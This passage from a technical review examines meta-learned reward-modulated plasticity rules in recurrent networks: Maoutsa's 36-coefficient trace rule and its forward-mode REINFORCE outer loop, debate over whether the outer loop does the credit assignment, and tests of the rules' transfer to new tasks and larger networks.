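Here $r_j$ is the firing rate of the sending neuron, $x_i$ is the summed input of the receiving neuron, and $\bar x_i$ is the running average of that input. The rule has 36 coefficients $\theta_{kl}$, which can be positive, negative or zero. If only $\theta_{11}$ is nonzero, the trace is the product of the sending neuron's firing rate and the deviation of the receiving neuron's input from its average, much like the trace in reward-modulated Hebbian learning. Terms with $l = 0$ depend only on the sending neuron, as in Cone and Shouval's rule for place cells.

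Raising deviations from a running average to a higher power can matter because the deviations themselves tend to cancel over time. Suppose a neuron's input jumps 0.5 above its average for one step and then stays 0.1 below it for five steps, because the average has risen. With constant presynaptic activity and no decay, a linear trace adds up to 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, so no record of the jump remains. A cubic trace adds up to 0.125 − 5 × 0.001 = 0.12, which preserves a record of the jump until the reward arrives.

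At the end of the trial, each weight changes by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \underbrace{\eta\,e_{ij}\,(R-\bar R)}_{\mu_{ij}} + \xi_{ij}$$

where $R$ is the reward, $\bar R$ the expected reward and $\xi_{ij}$ random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Maoutsa keeps a separate running average $\bar R$ for each type of trial, which avoids the drift that Frémaux and colleagues had found with a shared average.

### An outer gradient without backpropagation

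Learning a task takes several hundred trials, and backpropagating through all of them would need too much memory. Maoutsa therefore uses a version of REINFORCE in which the random "action" is the weight change itself. The coefficients change in proportion to

$$\sum_n\Big(\sum_{m>n}\delta R_m\Big)\,\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i,j}\xi^{\,n}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mu^{\,n}_{ij}}{\partial\theta_{kl}}$$

averaged over independent training sessions, where $n$ and $m$ number the trials and $\delta R_m$ is the reward prediction error on trial $m$. Suppose noise made a weight grow more than the rule proposed, and rewards on later trials were better than expected. If a larger coefficient would also have made that weight grow more, the outer loop raises the coefficient.

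The remaining quantity, $\partial\mu/\partial\theta$, is the effect of each coefficient on each proposed weight change. The program calculates it forwards in time by tracking how the neurons' states, the traces and the weights depend on each coefficient. This resembles real-time recurrent learning, except that the program differentiates with respect to 36 coefficients instead of every weight. For a network of 100 neurons, it stores 36 × 10,000 × 2 = 720,000 derivatives of the traces and weights, however many trials the network runs. The calculation is not local, so the claim to biological realism applies only to the inner loop.

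Maoutsa compared these sensitivities with direct numerical estimates over 500 trials, with only one coefficient different from zero, and found close agreement. This confirms the derivatives of the weight changes but does not test how reliably the noisy reward estimate leads to a good rule. When differentiating an update, the method also treats the reward prediction error as independent of the coefficients, although a different rule would have changed the rewards.

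Maoutsa applied the framework to cognitive tasks that gave reward only at the end of each trial, and found that different forms of plasticity led to qualitatively different learning trajectories and internal representations. A companion abstract, *Discovering neo-Hebbian plasticity rules for reward-driven training of RNNs*, adds that the network dynamics differ. Neuroscientists might therefore be able to tell candidate rules apart by recording activity during learning, even if animals end up behaving alike. The follow-up, *Learning to learn dynamical associations with reward-gated local plasticity*, extends the framework to memories that consist of a changing pattern of activity instead of a stable state.

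### Did the rule solve credit assignment or inherit a solution?

When backpropagation trains the outer loop, the three-factor rule may only be using a solution that backpropagation found. This is partly true of Backpropamine. Its cue-task network has 40,000 recurrent connections, each with its own $w$ and $\alpha$. As the example of neurons A and B showed, these coefficients can contain the spatial credit assignment in advance. They can't contain the answer to a particular episode, because each episode has new cues and a randomly chosen target. The inner loop still has to learn which cue matters, but the outer loop has already arranged the network so that a simple update in response to that cue has the right effect.

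*Meta-Learning Biologically Plausible Plasticity Rules with Random Feedback Pathways* (2022) raises the same problem for methods that learn the initial weights together with the rule, since it is then unclear which of them caused an improvement. The paper's own rules start from random weights, and a penalty on the coefficients favours simple rules. Maoutsa's rule is also less open to this objection than Backpropamine, because its 36 shared coefficients cannot encode which neuron excites the output and which inhibits it. The network has to learn that from the trace and the reward.

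The opposite approach is to accept that the outer loop supplies the feedback connections that assign credit, and to test how well they work. *Learning to Learn with Feedback and Local Plasticity* (2020) optimises credit assignment in this way. Its multilayer networks learn online through feedback connections that need not match the forward weights. They matched or exceeded a leading gradient-based method for online meta-learning, so credit assignment can be effective without copying the gradient.

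Defenders of the approach reply that evolution could have served as the outer loop in animals. Miconi and colleagues call evolution the original example of meta-learning, and the earlier evolved networks show that it can find modulated plasticity without derivatives. This answers the charge that the method is biologically impossible. But the outer loop still does the same share of the work, because the animal inherits evolution's solution instead of learning it. Evolution also selects on a single score, so, like weight perturbation, it has difficulty tuning many numbers at once. It could more plausibly find a few dozen coefficients than a separate one for every synapse.

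*NeuMoSync* (2026) avoids the two loops of meta-learning, on the grounds that meta-learning takes a lot of computation and requires access to a full distribution of tasks. It learns modulatory signals that adjust each neuron's weights and activation function, and trains the whole system by ordinary gradient descent. The paper reports faster adaptation to new tasks, with especially large gains on memorisation. However, the system still needs backpropagation to learn, whereas a meta-trained network can learn without it once the outer loop has finished.

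### Transfer to new tasks and larger networks

A learned rule that works beyond its training tasks is harder to dismiss as a stored solution. Schmidgall and Hays tested their spiking network on different numbers of cues, although the outer loop had used only five:

| Number of cues | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% |
| 3 | 96.7% |
| 5 (trained) | 95.6% |
| 7 | 94.2% |
| 15 | 68.7% |

Their character network also reached 64.1 percent on MNIST digits without further outer training, compared with 20 percent by chance if the task still had five choices. The walking robot trained only on flat ground but crossed rough terrain without falling. RMA did the same, so this success does not depend on plastic synapses. Linking two lists is the best evidence of the four because it required a new kind of inference, not just a longer or noisier version of the training task.

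All four tests kept the rule in the network where it had developed, along with that network's fixed weights. They show that the trained system generalises, but not that the rule would work in a different network. A rule with a separate coefficient for every connection cannot be moved directly to a larger network, because the additional connections would have no coefficients. Maoutsa's 36 numbers, however, could be copied into a network of any size. Researchers could test transfer directly by learning these numbers on small networks, freezing them, and using them to train a much larger network from random weights on an unrelated task.
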